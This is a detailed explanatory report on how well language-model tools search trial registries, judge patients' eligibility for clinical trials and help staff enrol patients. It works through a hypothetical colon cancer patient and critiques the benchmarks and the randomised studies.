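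The agent gave a relevant response to between 88% and 100% of the questions, depending on the model. Only 39% to 56% of its tool calls worked on the first attempt, but it usually recovered by trying something else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the experts rated the answers' factuality at 0.65 with Gemini and with DeepSeek's standard mode, but only 0.28 with DeepSeek's thinking mode, even though that mode had the best score for planning. A live connection to the registry therefore doesn't guarantee a factual answer. Vaccarella and colleagues don't report how many questions or experts they used, so the differences between models may be partly due to chance. They tested general questions about trials and the medical literature, not searches on behalf of a patient.

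AI companies now offer similar access through connectors, which let a chatbot query an outside database. Anthropic announced one for ClinicalTrials.gov in January 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic unveils Claude for Healthcare, expands life science features*, lists it among the tools for life sciences companies but does not say whether ordinary subscribers can use it.

OpenAI followed in September with a plugin that covers nine official sources, including ClinicalTrials.gov. According to OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026), the plugin is for healthcare organisations and eligible US clinicians. For each of five connected sources, physicians rated the accuracy of more than 93% of responses as good or better. OpenAI doesn't name the five, so the figure may not cover trials.

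Products for patients have focused on patients' own data. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) says adult users in the United States can connect their medical records and Apple Health, but it mentions no trial registry. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in March that Microsoft's Copilot Health can search for doctors by location, specialty and insurance, and it also mentioned no registry. Paying Claude subscribers in the United States can connect their records through a company called HealthEx. A family could therefore give a chatbot Joan's whole medical history and still get trial suggestions from its memory or a general web search.

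Joan's oncologist has more options, including Mednet's TrialMatch, a free tool that lets oncologists describe a patient in plain language and get a list of enrolling cancer trials, with a reason each one fits. SWOG, a US network that runs cancer trials, announced the tool's launch in August, together with a study to test it (*TrialMatch*, 2026). The National Cancer Institute supported the tool with a $2 million contract.

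### What looking up the number fixes

In a well-designed grounded system, software can copy the NCT number, title and link from the retrieved record, so the model doesn't need to write the number itself. This rules out fabricated identifiers and prevents most misattributed ones, although a model that describes ten trials in one answer can still attach a detail from one trial to another.

If the model writes the registry numbers itself, software can look up each one and check that the record's title and condition match the trial the model described. The same lookup returns the recruitment status, so the software can also remove any trial the registry lists as closed.

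Wrong descriptions are harder to prevent. In *CLINICALTRIALSHUB*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked three models to answer medical questions using only a supplied document. The same models then judged all the answers, including their own, and an answer passed only if the document supported every factual sentence in it. The pass rate was 90% for Gemini 3 Pro, 77% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 68% for GPT-5.1. The documents were not trial records and newer models are now available, but the failures are similar to those Williams found in summaries of trial records.

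A lookup does nothing about omissions, because it can check only the trials that the tool has already suggested.

### How often is the registry itself wrong?

Everything above depends on the registry being right. The most direct test of that is old. *ClinicalTrials.gov as a Data Source* (Pfiffner, Oh and colleagues, 2014) examined 437 trials that the registry listed as open or about to open in the summer of 2013. The trials covered cataract, rheumatoid arthritis, neuroblastoma (a childhood cancer) and the cancer drug Gleevec. In 104 records (24%), the study's completion date had already passed. The rate was 46% for cataract, 14% for Gleevec and 15% for neuroblastoma, so cancer records seem to have been more up to date.

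The team then tried to contact 146 of the trials that had a US site. They called each location up to three times and sent an email, starting with the site nearest to Boston. They couldn't reach anyone at 45 trials (31%), and 74 confirmed that they were still recruiting. The paper gives this as 53%, but 74 out of 146 is 51%. The other 72 trials had not necessarily closed, because they include the 45 that the team couldn't reach. Of the 101 trials the team reached, 73% were recruiting.

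There seems to be no recent phone survey of the same kind, so the current rate is uncertain. Newer studies of the records suggest that the problem has not gone away. *The scientific chaos phase of the great pandemic* followed 490 COVID-19 trials from the World Health Organization's database and checked their status again in August 2022. It counts 67% as out of date, which is probably too high because it includes every trial marked "not recruiting" whose start date had passed, and some of those may have correctly stopped taking patients. About 36% were still marked as recruiting after their own completion date, which is a more useful figure. Researchers set up many of these trials in a hurry during an emergency, so the rate for cancer trials may well be lower.

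ClinicalTrials.gov changes a trial's status to "unknown" when its completion date has passed and nobody has verified the status within the last two years, as *Targeting Regulatory Noncoding RNAs in Human Cancer* explains. In *Cross-Sectional Survey of Clinical Trials of Stem Cell Therapy for Heart Disease*, 47 of 241 trials (19.5%) had this status. The rule eventually flags abandoned records, but a trial that has stopped recruiting can keep its "recruiting" label for up to two years after the last check, or longer if its planned completion date is still in the future. During that time, a filter for recruiting trials would still include it.

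#### Closed sites and arms

A trial can be open overall but closed at the hospital nearest Joan. *Conceptual Framework to Support Clinical Trial Optimization and End-to-End Enrollment Workflow*, published in 2019, cites a delay of about five months before changes at individual sites appear in the public databases. If that still holds, a site that stopped recruiting in June could look open until November.

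Many early cancer trials also have several arms or cohorts, each for a different type of tumour or mutation, and these can fill up separately. Joan might match a trial perfectly and still find that its cohort for KRAS-mutated colon cancer is full. The 2019 article found no combined public or commercial source that tracked open cohorts across all sites. For TrialGPT 2.0, the Chicago team updated its list every week with changes in trial status and in which cohorts and arms were open. That is possible for one hospital's list but much harder for a national chatbot.

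#### Criteria missing from the record

A trial's full protocol may contain conditions that its registry record leaves out. Even if a model correctly finds that Joan meets every criterion in the record, she may still be ineligible under the protocol. The evidence on how often this happens is indirect. Park and colleagues compared 100 published papers with the registry records of the same trials and found that the papers often contained eligibility details that the records lacked. Because the study used papers instead of protocols and covered only finished trials, it can't give a rate for trials that are still recruiting.

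#### Trials listed only elsewhere

ClinicalTrials.gov includes many trials from outside the United States, but some trials appear only in other countries' registries. *Geographic disparities in access to cancer clinical trials in India*, for example, drew its trials from India's national registry. A chatbot connected only to ClinicalTrials.gov will not find trials registered only elsewhere.

The size of this gap is uncertain. Park and colleagues estimate that the medical literature contains up to 899,846 trials that are not on ClinicalTrials.gov. This is a very loose upper limit, because it comes from a deliberately broad PubMed search that also picks up papers that aren't about trials, and because several papers can report on one trial. A stricter search found 138,279 papers, of which 35,671 had a link to a ClinicalTrials.gov record. Some of the remaining papers, about 103,000, may be about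 registered trials but not include the registration number.

For a patient in North America, a poor search is probably the bigger problem, as it was for the Canadian navigators.

### What a listing means

ClinicalTrials.gov carries a notice that the US government does not review or approve the safety and science of every study on the site, though families may take a listing as a sign of approval. Staff at the National Library of Medicine check the records for obvious errors and missing information, but don't assess whether the treatment is promising or the study well designed. Some listed studies come from clinics that charge people to take part.

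Connecting a model to a registry can make this misunderstanding worse. An answer with a genuine NCT number and a link to a government website looks more trustworthy than one without them, although the link shows only that someone registered the study. A chatbot that suggests trials could easily add a sentence explaining this.

### What software can check and what needs a phone call

Besides reading the status field, software can compare the "recruiting" label with the completion date and warn the user if nobody has updated the record for a long time. The Indian study similarly calculated each trial's planned closing date from its start date and duration. Such checks would be useful, since Pfiffner and colleagues found that trials that had closed had usually gone longer without an update than those still open. But these checks can only identify suspicious records, and a recent update doesn't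 prove that there is a place for Joan.

| Question | What software can check | What Joan has to ask the trial site |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the right trial? | Whether the NCT number exists and the title and condition match | Usually nothing |
| Is it open? | The listed status, the last update and the planned completion date | Whether this hospital is taking patients now |
| Is there a place for her? | Whether the record lists a cohort for her type of tumour | Whether that cohort is full |
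| Could she qualify? | Age, sex, diagnosis and clear conflicts with the published criteria | Whether her first chemotherapy counts, and what else the protocol requires |
| Could she take part? | The distance to the nearest listed site | How often she would have to travel and what she would have to pay |

Some criteria can't be checked from any database because they concern what a patient is willing or able to do, such as walking on a treadmill, so someone has to ask the patient. In Pfiffner and colleagues' sample, between 47% and 61% of trials had at least one criterion of this kind, depending on the area.

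The call may also take persistence. Pfiffner and colleagues failed to reach almost a third of the trials they tried, and a recently updated record didn't guarantee an answer. A good tool would therefore give Joan contact details for several sites and the trial's central office, and wouldn't treat an unanswered call as a sign that the trial has closed.

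## How accurately do models judge whether a patient is eligible?

After a search produces a list of trials, a trial-matching system must judge which ones Joan could enter. In recent tests, the best systems agreed with the reference answer for roughly 80% to 90% of patient-trial pairs. Many disagreements arose because facts were missing from the patient's notes, and systems handle missing facts differently. Even 90% accuracy can leave a family with a list of mostly unsuitable trials, because so few trials suit any one patient.

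### From criteria to a verdict

Most systems judge one criterion at a time. The original TrialGPT gives the model the patient's notes as numbered sentences, together with the trial's title, summary and criteria. For each criterion, the model writes a short explanation, lists the sentences that support it and then picks a label. Jin and colleagues ask for the explanation first so that the label can build on it.

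The labels for an inclusion criterion are "included", "not included", "not enough information" and "not applicable". Exclusion criteria have their own labels, including "excluded" and "not excluded", because their wording is often ambiguous. For example, a list of exclusions may contain either "Pregnancy" or "The patient should not be pregnant" to mean the same thing.

Suppose a system assesses Joan on 5 December 2026 for an invented trial that would give her its first dose on 4 January. Her notes contain four relevant sentences:

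1. Surgery for colon cancer in November 2023, then chemotherapy until May 2024.
2. Liver metastases found in December 2025; second chemotherapy regimen from January 2026, last dose 20 November.
3. Brain MRI shows no evidence of metastases.
4. Kidney function slightly below normal.

| Criterion | Sentences to cite | Correct label | How a model could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion: at most one earlier line of chemotherapy for metastatic disease, counting chemotherapy after surgery only if the cancer returned within six months | 1, 2 | Included | It counts both courses, although the cancer took 19 months to return |
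| Inclusion: creatinine clearance, a measure of kidney function, of at least 50 mL per minute | 4 | Not enough information | It treats "slightly below normal" as a pass or a fail |
| Exclusion: chemotherapy in the 28 days before the first dose | 2 | Not excluded | It counts the 15 days up to today instead of the 45 days up to the first dose |
| Exclusion: brain metastases | 3 | Not excluded | It picks up "brain" and "metastases" but not "no" |

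The system then has to combine these labels into one verdict, which for Joan depends on how it treats the missing kidney result. In *AI-Driven Patient Screening for Clinical Trials in Pancreatic Cancer* (2026), Claessens and eight co-authors resolved in the patient's favour every criterion that the notes could not settle, so Joan would pass. *TrialTriage, a Semiautonomous Prescreening Workflow for Resolving Ambiguity* describes a stricter system for a phase 1 trial, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 extracts the facts and fixed rules sort the patients. It classifies a patient as eligible only if the notes show that she meets all seven criteria, so it would presumably classify Joan as "ambiguous".

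TrialGPT instead gives each trial a score. The score can be a percentage, such as the share of inclusion criteria that Joan meets (one of two here), or the model can use all the labels to rate her eligibility from −100 to 100.

*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) presents VERDICT, a newer system that reports its assumptions. VERDICT builds on SATIR's formal constraints and marks each criterion as observed in the notes, filled in by a stated rule, or unresolved. A solver, a program that checks whether a set of constraints can all be true together, then works out the verdict. If no rule covered the kidney test, VERDICT would judge Joan eligible on the assumption that her clearance is at least 50. It would also list the smallest changes that would reverse its verdict, so Joan would know which test result to ask about.

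Real criteria can be more complicated than these four. When a trial has several cohorts, Zhou and colleagues have the model pick out those relevant to the patient and judge her eligibility for each separately. Genetic criteria often combine "and", "or" and "not", for instance by accepting patients with either of two KRAS mutations but excluding those with a BRAF mutation.

In *Enhancing biomarker based oncology trial matching using large language models*, Alkhoury, Shaik and colleagues (2025) tested how well models extract such genetic criteria from 50 trial descriptions. They used the F2 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives recall more weight than precision. With simple instructions, GPT-4 scored 0.56 for inclusion criteria and 0.42 for exclusion criteria. A small open model, Hermes-2-Pro-Mistral-7B, scored 0.98 and 0.66. Further training on labelled examples raised its exclusion score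 to 0.93. These models are old, but missed exclusions are still worth testing for, because they can send a patient to a trial she isn't eligible for.

### How errors add up

If a model labels each criterion correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it has about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of labeling every criterion correctly in a trial with 20 criteria.

The verdict can still be right when some of the labels are wrong. If Joan fails three criteria, the model has to identify only one of them to reject her correctly. But if she meets all 20, one wrong label is enough for a strict system to reject her. With only pass and fail labels, and 95% accuracy on each criterion, that would happen to 64% of eligible patients. A patient who fails exactly one criterion would be accepted only 2% of the time, because the model would have to get that criterion wrong and the other 19 right (0.05 ×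 0.95¹⁹). A strict system is therefore much more likely to reject an eligible patient than to accept an ineligible one.

Morrison, Sushil and Young (2025) also warn in *A systematic review of trial-matching pipelines using large language models* that strict matching often excludes patients who might still be eligible under more practical constraints. One of the 31 studies they reviewed got better results by giving important criteria more weight.

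Real errors are not independent, so the 36% is only a rough guide. If a model miscounts Joan's courses of chemotherapy, it may get every criterion about earlier treatment wrong. If her notes leave out her blood tests, its judgments on all the laboratory criteria become less reliable. Errors therefore cluster in some patient-trial pairs, which leaves more pairs with none. At 95% accuracy, a model makes one error on average when it judges a patient against a trial with 20 criteria. If errors always came in groups of four, with no more than one group per pair, only a quarter of pairs would contain any, so 75% would be entirely correct.

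Differences in difficulty among the criteria do not have the same effect. Suppose the model is right 99% of the time on 16 easy criteria and 79% of the time on four hard ones. Its average accuracy is still 95%, but if the errors are independent, the chance of getting all 20 right falls slightly, to 33%.

In one study in the review, GPT-4o agreed with human raters on 96.7% of criteria and judged 90.7% of patient-trial matches correctly. If errors were independent, the share of pairs with every criterion judged correctly would fall to about 90% with only three criteria, and cancer trials usually have far more. So either the errors clustered or many of them didn't change the verdict.

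### The public test sets

This research relies mainly on three public collections. SIGIR 2016 is named after a research group on information retrieval, and the other two come from the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of search competitions.

| Test set | Invented patients | Average length of notes | Possible labels for a trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIGIR 2016 | 60 (TrialGPT used 58) | 89 words | Would not refer; would consider referring; highly likely to refer |
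| TREC 2021 | 75 | 156 words | Irrelevant; excluded; eligible |
| TREC 2022 | 50 | 110 words | Irrelevant; excluded; eligible |

All three collections were built to test search engines. Assessors labelled only trials that some search method had already found, so a suitable trial that every method missed has no label and usually counts as irrelevant. The SIGIR labels record whether an assessor would refer the patient, not whether she meets the criteria. None of the collections has an explicit rule for missing information, so if a system assumes Joan's kidneys are healthy enough, its answer may match the label only if the assessor assumed the same.

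Some labels are also wrong. *TrialJev* (Ibrahim, Hamblin and Haibe-Kains, 2026) found 82 pairs in TREC 2022 that assessors had marked eligible even though the patient's age or sex was outside the trial's limits, about 2% of the 3,939 pairs marked eligible. Newer models may also have seen the collections in training, because the labels have been public for years.

Researchers also use the labels differently. TREC 2022 has 28,419 irrelevant patient-trial pairs, 3,036 excluded ones and 3,939 eligible ones. Rejecting a heart failure trial for a patient with colon cancer is easy, so a study that keeps the irrelevant pairs sets an easier test than one that drops them. Some studies merge "excluded" with "eligible", and so test only whether a trial is relevant to the patient.

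### What the tests found

| System and source | Cases | Source of the reference answers | Model | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrialGPT, Jin and colleagues | 1,015 criteria, 53 invented patients from SIGIR 2016 | Consensus of three physicians | GPT-4 | 87.3% of criteria |
| VERDICT | 552 pairs from SIGIR 2016 | Five GPT-5 judges; a clinician checked a sample | GPT-4.1 | 90.2% of pairs |
| VERDICT | 363 pairs from TREC 2021 | TREC assessors | GPT-5-mini | 83.8% of pairs |
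| TrialJev, Ibrahim and colleagues | 6,975 pairs from TREC 2022 | TREC assessors | Qwen3.8-27B with further training | 81.8% of pairs |
| PANCR-AI, Claessens | 341 pairs, 85 real patients | Two blinded oncologists, with a third to settle disagreements | GPT-4.5 | 87.7% of pairs |

These similar percentages don't measure the same thing. On TREC 2022, a program that always answered "eligible" would score 56%, and on the French pancreatic cancer cases it would score 53%. Fang and colleagues report that TrialGPT 2.0 agreed with the clinicians' consensus on 89.0% of 900 pairs from 100 real patients. Their test used three categories, and 723 of the pairs were "low fit". A program that always answered "low fit" would have scored 80%, which makes 89% much less impressive. TrialGPT 2.0 did worst on the "possible" matches, agreeing with the clinicians on only 27 of 59.

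#### TrialGPT in 2024

TrialGPT's result is now mostly of historical interest. The three physicians individually agreed with their consensus 88.7% to 90.0% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4 did (87.3%). The comparison favours the physicians a little, since their individual answers went into the consensus. GPT-4 correctly judged 89.9% of inclusion criteria and 85.9% of exclusion criteria. It identified every criterion that excluded a patient, and its errors were mostly confusions between "not excluded", "not enough information" and "not applicable", which often don't change the verdict.

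The model cited 88% of the sentences that the physicians considered relevant, and 90% of the sentences it cited were relevant. The physicians judged 26 explanations (2.6%) to be wrong. The most common error, in almost a third of these, was reporting that the notes had too little information when the answer could be inferred from them.

Jin and colleagues tested how well the combined scores identified trials that excluded a patient. Even with good labels, the best combination reached only 0.80 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

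#### VERDICT and missing information

VERDICT's 90.2% on SIGIR 2016 partly reflects agreement between two OpenAI models, because GPT-5 supplied the reference answers. Its 83.8% on TREC 2021 is more convincing, because people labelled those pairs and the team had not used them to develop the system. VERDICT's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.83, compared with 0.78 for the best system without a solver using the same model.

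The team traced the cause of all 59 errors in the TREC test. In 31 of them (53%), VERDICT had read the criteria correctly, but its assumption about missing information differed from the one the label implied. Another 14 came from TREC labels that were looser than strict eligibility. Only 10 came from misreading the text. The remaining four involved criteria that no patient record could settle, or a trial description with its inclusion criteria missing.

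If that pattern holds for other systems, better reading alone will not raise the scores much. A hospital would gain more by deciding what its system should assume when a result is missing, and checking that the system follows that rule. Ordinary language-model matchers follow such rules unreliably. When the team gave GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini explicit rules for missing information, the models reached the verdict the rules required only 65% to 68% of the time. Applying the rules separately to each criterion raised this to between 71% and 81%.

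The reasons that models give can also be misleading. In another test, the team edited rejected patients' records so that the model's stated reason no longer applied. The verdict changed in only 27% to 65% of cases, depending on the system. A clinician checked a sample of the edited records and judged about a fifth invalid, so the true rates are uncertain. Even so, if a chatbot tells Joan that only her kidney result rules her out, she can't count on a better result changing its answer. VERDICT can still encode a fact wrongly, but it avoids this problem for the facts it has encoded because the solver derives the reasons and the verdict from the same constraints.

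#### Where to set the cut-off

TrialJev, by contrast, gives no reasons. The model reads the patient's notes and the trial record once and produces a probability that the patient is eligible in about a fifth of a second. Ibrahim and colleagues intend it for deciding which trials a person or a slower system should examine first.

Their comparison with Jev, a commercial model, shows that accuracy can depend heavily on the cut-off. Jev was about as good as TrialJev at ranking eligible pairs above excluded ones, but with its standard cut-off of 50% it classified only 24% of pairs as eligible, and its accuracy was 64%. After the team adjusted Jev's decisions using 15 patients from TREC 2021, its accuracy on the test patients rose to 81%. Newer models aren't necessarily more accurate. When the team asked models not trained for this task for a one-word answer, Qwen3.5-27B scored 73% and the more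 recent Qwen3.8-27B scored 62%.

### Invented patients and real records

Real patient records are longer than the tidy paragraph usually written for an invented patient, and they repeat and sometimes contradict themselves. One public collection from 2018, n2c2, has notes from 288 real patients with diabetes, averaging 2,711 words. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) report a kappa of 0.54 for agreement between its two medical annotators, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A model is unlikely to score close to 100% against labels on which experts often disagreed.

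Li and colleagues also checked which criteria can be found in real patient records, using five trials for dementia or Alzheimer's disease that had screened patients at the Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group. Database queries and simple text searches found age, sex and similar details for every patient, but found no results for cognitive tests or gene tests, which matter a great deal in these trials. Some of those results may have been in doctors' free-text notes, but others probably did not exist until the trial team ordered the tests.

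PANCR-AI is the best recent test with real patients and independent doctors. Claessens and colleagues took 85 people with advanced pancreatic cancer whose cases had gone to a tumour board, a meeting of specialists, at one French cancer centre between 2018 and 2023. They paired each patient with whichever of 12 trials were open at the time, which made 341 pairs. Two oncologists who had not treated the patients judged each pair without seeing each other's answers and found 180 eligible.

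| Model | Eligible pairs found, out of 180 | Ineligible pairs rejected, out of 161 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 151 (83.9%) | 148 (91.9%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 150 (83.3%) | 149 (92.5%) |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.3 | 166 (92.2%) | 149 (92.5%) |

GPT-4.5 missed 29 eligible pairs, about one in six, and wrongly accepted 13. The misses are serious for people with pancreatic cancer, who often have little time to look for another trial. The published table labels the misses as false positives and the wrong acceptances as false negatives, but its percentages match the counts only if those labels are swapped.

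The task was also easier than real prescreening. The models read a tumour-board report summarising each case instead of the whole record. The team removed criteria about biological samples, life expectancy, contraception and consent, because the reports didn't cover them. In seven of the 12 trials, half or fewer of the inclusion criteria remained. Both the oncologists and the models then counted anything unclear in the patient's favour, which removed the problem that caused most of VERDICT's errors. The confidence intervals are probably too narrow, because they were calculated as if the 341 pairs, which come from 85 patients and 12 trials, were unrelated.

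The models disagreed with the oncologists more often on long criteria. They also had trouble deciding which past illnesses mattered and whether a recent condition had cleared up. Age, pregnancy and the location of metastases caused few problems.

A model can also read a record correctly but misjudge what it means for eligibility. Fang and colleagues describe a patient with lung cancer whom TrialGPT 2.0 ruled out of a trial for people starting treatment, because the notes mentioned earlier chemotherapy. Doctors had given that chemotherapy after mistaking the lung tumour for metastases from another cancer. The lung tumour was effectively untreated, so the clinicians kept the trial on the list.

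Morrison and colleagues' review shows that evidence from real records was thin until early 2025. According to its abstract, 16 studies used synthetic data, 14 used real patient data and one used both. The main text breaks the studies down differently, grouping public synthetic data with real records that had the names removed. Only two studies used data from ongoing randomised trials.

GPT-4 and GPT-4o judged individual criteria with 68% to 97% accuracy across the studies. GPT-4 scored 68% on real hospital records, while TrialGPT scored 87% on invented patients. The two studies used different criteria and scoring, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the records. Small tests could also overstate a model's accuracy. In one study, GPT-3.5 was right in all 20 cases of a first test but in only 79% of a larger set of 100.

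The review found that GPT-4 did best in every study that compared models directly. That conclusion is out of date, and PANCR-AI shows that a small model can beat larger ones on a particular hospital's notes. Nobody seems to have published a test of the strongest current models on full, unedited records with independent doctors as judges.

### When suitable trials are rare

In PANCR-AI, more than half of the pairs were eligible because the team had already narrowed the list to trials for advanced pancreatic cancer. In a wider search, a smaller share of the trials are suitable, so a larger share of those the system accepts will be wrong. If 10 of 1,000 trials suit Joan, a system that accepts 90% of suitable trials (its sensitivity) and rejects 90% of unsuitable ones (its specificity) would accept 9 suitable trials and 99 of the 990 unsuitable ones. Only 8% of the 108 trials on Joan's list would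 suit her.

GPT-4.5's results in PANCR-AI lead to much the same conclusion. Of the French pairs it accepted, 92% were eligible. If 10 of 1,000 trials were suitable, then with the same sensitivity and specificity it would accept about 8 suitable trials and 80 unsuitable ones, and its precision would fall to less than 10%. For half the trials on Joan's list to be suitable, a system with 90% sensitivity would need a specificity of about 99.1%.

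This makes overall accuracy a poor measure for rare matches. A program that rejected all 1,000 trials would be 99% accurate but miss every match. *Artificial intelligence in clinical trial participant recruitment and retention*, a meta-analysis that covers machine-learning tools in general, reports a pooled accuracy of 93% for identifying eligibility criteria. Pooled sensitivity was only 80% and precision 84%. These two measures are more useful to a coordinator because they reflect how much the tools miss and how many of their suggestions are wrong.

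The example is somewhat too pessimistic. Most of the 990 unsuitable trials would concern other diseases, and a model would reject those easily, so its specificity would be higher across the whole registry than among the colon cancer trials Joan nearly qualifies for. A good search also removes most of the irrelevant trials first, and a ranked list can put the strongest matches at the top. But a precision figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the tested trials were suitable. For example, TrialJev's ten highest-ranked trials for each patient included 9.4 eligible ones on average, but ten picked at random from the same list would have included 5.9.

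### Does the verdict change with race, sex, age or language?

A fair system should give the same verdict for two patients who differ only in a detail that the trial's criteria don't mention. The closest published test for trial matching, *Mitigating the Risk of Health Inequity Exacerbated by Large Language Models* (Ji, Ma and colleagues, 2024), added details such as race, sex, low income or homelessness to patients' notes from SIGIR and TREC. It then scored how well models ranked the trials, with the highest score for putting the most suitable trials first.

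GPT-4 scored 71.4% with the original notes and between 71.0% and 74.1% when the notes mentioned race or sex. Much of this variation may be noise, because the scores for patients described as "Black" (73.2%) and "African American" (74.1%) differed by almost a third of the whole range, even though the two terms refer to largely the same people. Llama 3 8B, a smaller model, varied more, from 67.7% for Native American patients to 72.6% for Asian patients.

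The results for social circumstances are harder to interpret. Llama 3 scored 68.8% with the original notes, 57.4% when the notes described the patient as LGBT+ and 83.4% when they described the patient as unemployed. Mentioning unemployment has no obvious reason to make a model about 15 points better at ranking trials, so the test's design may explain part of the difference. Disability raises a separate problem because it can be a legitimate reason for exclusion.

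Ji and colleagues also trained models to ignore such details. This narrowed the range of Llama 3's scores by race and sex to less than one point, but its score for disabled patients fell from 79.1% to 59.9%.

None of these scores measures how often an individual patient's verdict changed. A ranking can get worse without any trial moving from "eligible" to "ineligible", and an average can stay the same while some patients gain trials and others lose them. Comparing verdicts on pairs of otherwise identical notes would test this directly.

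Researchers have already built such a test for pain treatment. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) gives a model each case under eight identities (four races for each of two sexes) and keeps every other word the same. One version states the patient's race and sex, and another suggests them only through a name. The larger of its two studies covers 24 model configurations. The same design would work for eligibility if the tester left out trials that restrict entry by sex.

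Studies of language models in medicine generally give good reason to test eligibility judgments for demographic bias. *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models* cites a 2025 review in which 22 of 24 studies found such bias, including 10 of the 11 that looked at race or ethnicity. The true rate could be lower, because studies that find bias may be easier to publish and many of the models were old. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* gives an example in which GPT-3.5 predicted death rates of 56.5% for White patients and up to 62.3% for Black patients. If a trial requires a certain life expectancy, a difference like that could change whether the model judges a patient eligible.

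There seems to be no published test that changes only a patient's age or the language of the notes and then compares eligibility verdicts. A test of age would have to keep the patient within each trial's age limits, for example by making Joan 71 instead of 61 in a trial open to anyone over 18. The notes in PANCR-AI were in French, and Claessens and colleagues suggest that Mistral's training on French text may explain why it beat two much larger models. But they did not run the same notes in English, so the study can't separate the effect of language from other differences between the models.

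## Do these systems help clinical staff find and enrol patients?

In most studies that tested it, AI helped research staff find more eligible patients or judge eligibility faster. There is much less evidence that it increases enrolment. In a randomised study in heart failure, almost twice as many patients enrolled when AI did the first screening. A much larger randomised study in cancer, in which AI triggered emails to oncologists, found no effect on enrolment.

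### A randomised study in heart failure

The heart failure result comes from *AI Screening for Heart Failure Clinical Trial Speeds Up Enrollment, Study Finds*, in which the Massachusetts hospital group Mass General Brigham describes its own research. The group's researchers built RECTIFIER, a tool that uses a language model to check patients' notes against eligibility criteria. They used it to recruit for COPILOT-HF, a trial of a programme for getting people with heart failure onto the best available treatment.

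According to TrialX's copy of the registry entry for *Manual Versus AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Screening Using Large-Language Models*, a database query first picked out patients who might be eligible. The researchers then randomly assigned 4,476 patients to AI-assisted or manual review. In the AI group, the AI tool RECTIFIER checked symptoms, chronic diseases and medicines, and staff quickly reviewed the charts it had marked eligible. In the manual group, staff did the whole review themselves. Navigators who didn't know which method had found each patient then phoned the eligible patients to offer them the trial.

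| | AI-assisted review | Manual review |
|---|---|---|
| Patients found eligible | 458 | 284 |
| Patients who enrolled | 35 | 19 |
| Share of eligible patients who enrolled | 7.6% | 6.7% |

Staff found about 20% of patients eligible with RECTIFIER and 13% without it, assuming the two groups were equal in size. Enrolment was 1.8 times as high with RECTIFIER, but there were only 54 enrolments in total, so the true ratio could plausibly be from about 1.1 to 3.2.

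Much of the advantage probably came from speed, because both groups had the same fixed period for screening and staff who have to read every chart get through fewer of them. A hospital with enough staff to read every chart in time might therefore gain much less from the tool. Accuracy may also have helped a little. In an earlier test described in *The potential of artificial intelligence in clinical trials*, RECTIFIER was 97.9% to 100% accurate on 13 criteria, compared with 91.7% to 100% for trained staff.

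As the last row of the table shows, the extra patients the tool found enrolled at about the same rate as those staff had found by hand. This is somewhat reassuring, because a tool can find more "eligible" patients simply by being less strict, and those patients would be less likely to enrol.

The study covered one trial in one hospital group. Mass General Brigham doesn't name the language model. HealthDay's *AI-Assisted Screening Tool Speeds Trial Eligibility Determination* (2025) reports that the results came out in February 2025, so the model must date from 2024 or earlier. Three of the researchers, including the lead author, hold shares in AIwithCare. The researchers found no significant differences by race, gender or ethnicity between the patients enrolled through the two methods, but 54 people are too few to rule out a fairly large difference.

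### Reading cancer records with and without AI

Another randomised study compared how accurately research staff alone, AI alone, and staff supported by AI read cancer records (Winship Cancer Institute, *Study shows AI can help identify more patients for cancer clinical trials*). It used old records and offered nobody a trial, so it could not measure enrolment.

Staff with AI support were the most accurate, and AI alone was less accurate than staff alone. Winship gives no percentages, but Massive Bio's *Joint Human and AI Teams Bring Real-Time Trial Matching* reports figures from a 2025 cancer conference. Two research coordinators reviewed 356 charts of patients with lung or colorectal cancer, and software highlighted relevant details in some of them. They were 76.1% accurate with the software and 71.5% accurate without it. Massive Bio has its own trial-matching system, so it isn't a neutral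 source.

The improvement of 4.6 percentage points is useful, but even with support the coordinators were wrong almost a quarter of the time. The support helped most with tumour biomarkers and cancer stage, which staff often get wrong. A patient like Joan could benefit, because her KRAS test result may appear in only one laboratory report among hundreds of pages.

The researchers designed the study mainly to measure speed. *Human-AI teams to improve accuracy and timeliness of oncology trial prescreening*, an abstract on the interim results, describes a test of whether staff with AI support did at least as well as staff without it on 13 common eligibility criteria. It calls the software "natural language processing", a broader term than "language model", so the results may not apply to tools such as TrialGPT.

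In 2024, the software's maker, Mendel.ai, announced that prescreening with AI was more accurate and faster, according to Clinical Trials Arena. The final results confirmed the gain in accuracy, but AI did not significantly reduce the time staff needed for each chart. Mendel.ai funded the study. Winship says the company had no role in the design, data collection or analysis, but Clinical Trials Arena says the company conducted the trial with the University of Pennsylvania.

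Ravi Parikh, who co-led the study, estimates that the better accuracy would let a busy cancer centre screen 10 to 20 more patients a week and offer a trial to at least one more patient a day. This projection is based on chart reviews and assumes that staff would have time to approach all of these patients.

### Faster decisions with TrialGPT 2.0

Fang and colleagues measured how much time clinicians saved with TrialGPT 2.0, the NIH system that ran on GPT-4.1. They paired each of 100 referral notes from the National Cancer Institute with nine cancer trials, and two clinicians each judged all 900 patient-trial pairs. One had TrialGPT's assessments for the first 50 patients and worked unaided on the other 50, while the other did the reverse. Each patient was therefore judged once with help and once without, and a difference in speed between the two clinicians could not explain the result.

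With TrialGPT, the average decision time per patient fell by 55%, from 129.8 to 58.4 seconds. It fell by a similar proportion in both halves of the experiment, from 100.9 to 41.2 seconds in one and from 158.8 to 75.5 seconds in the other.

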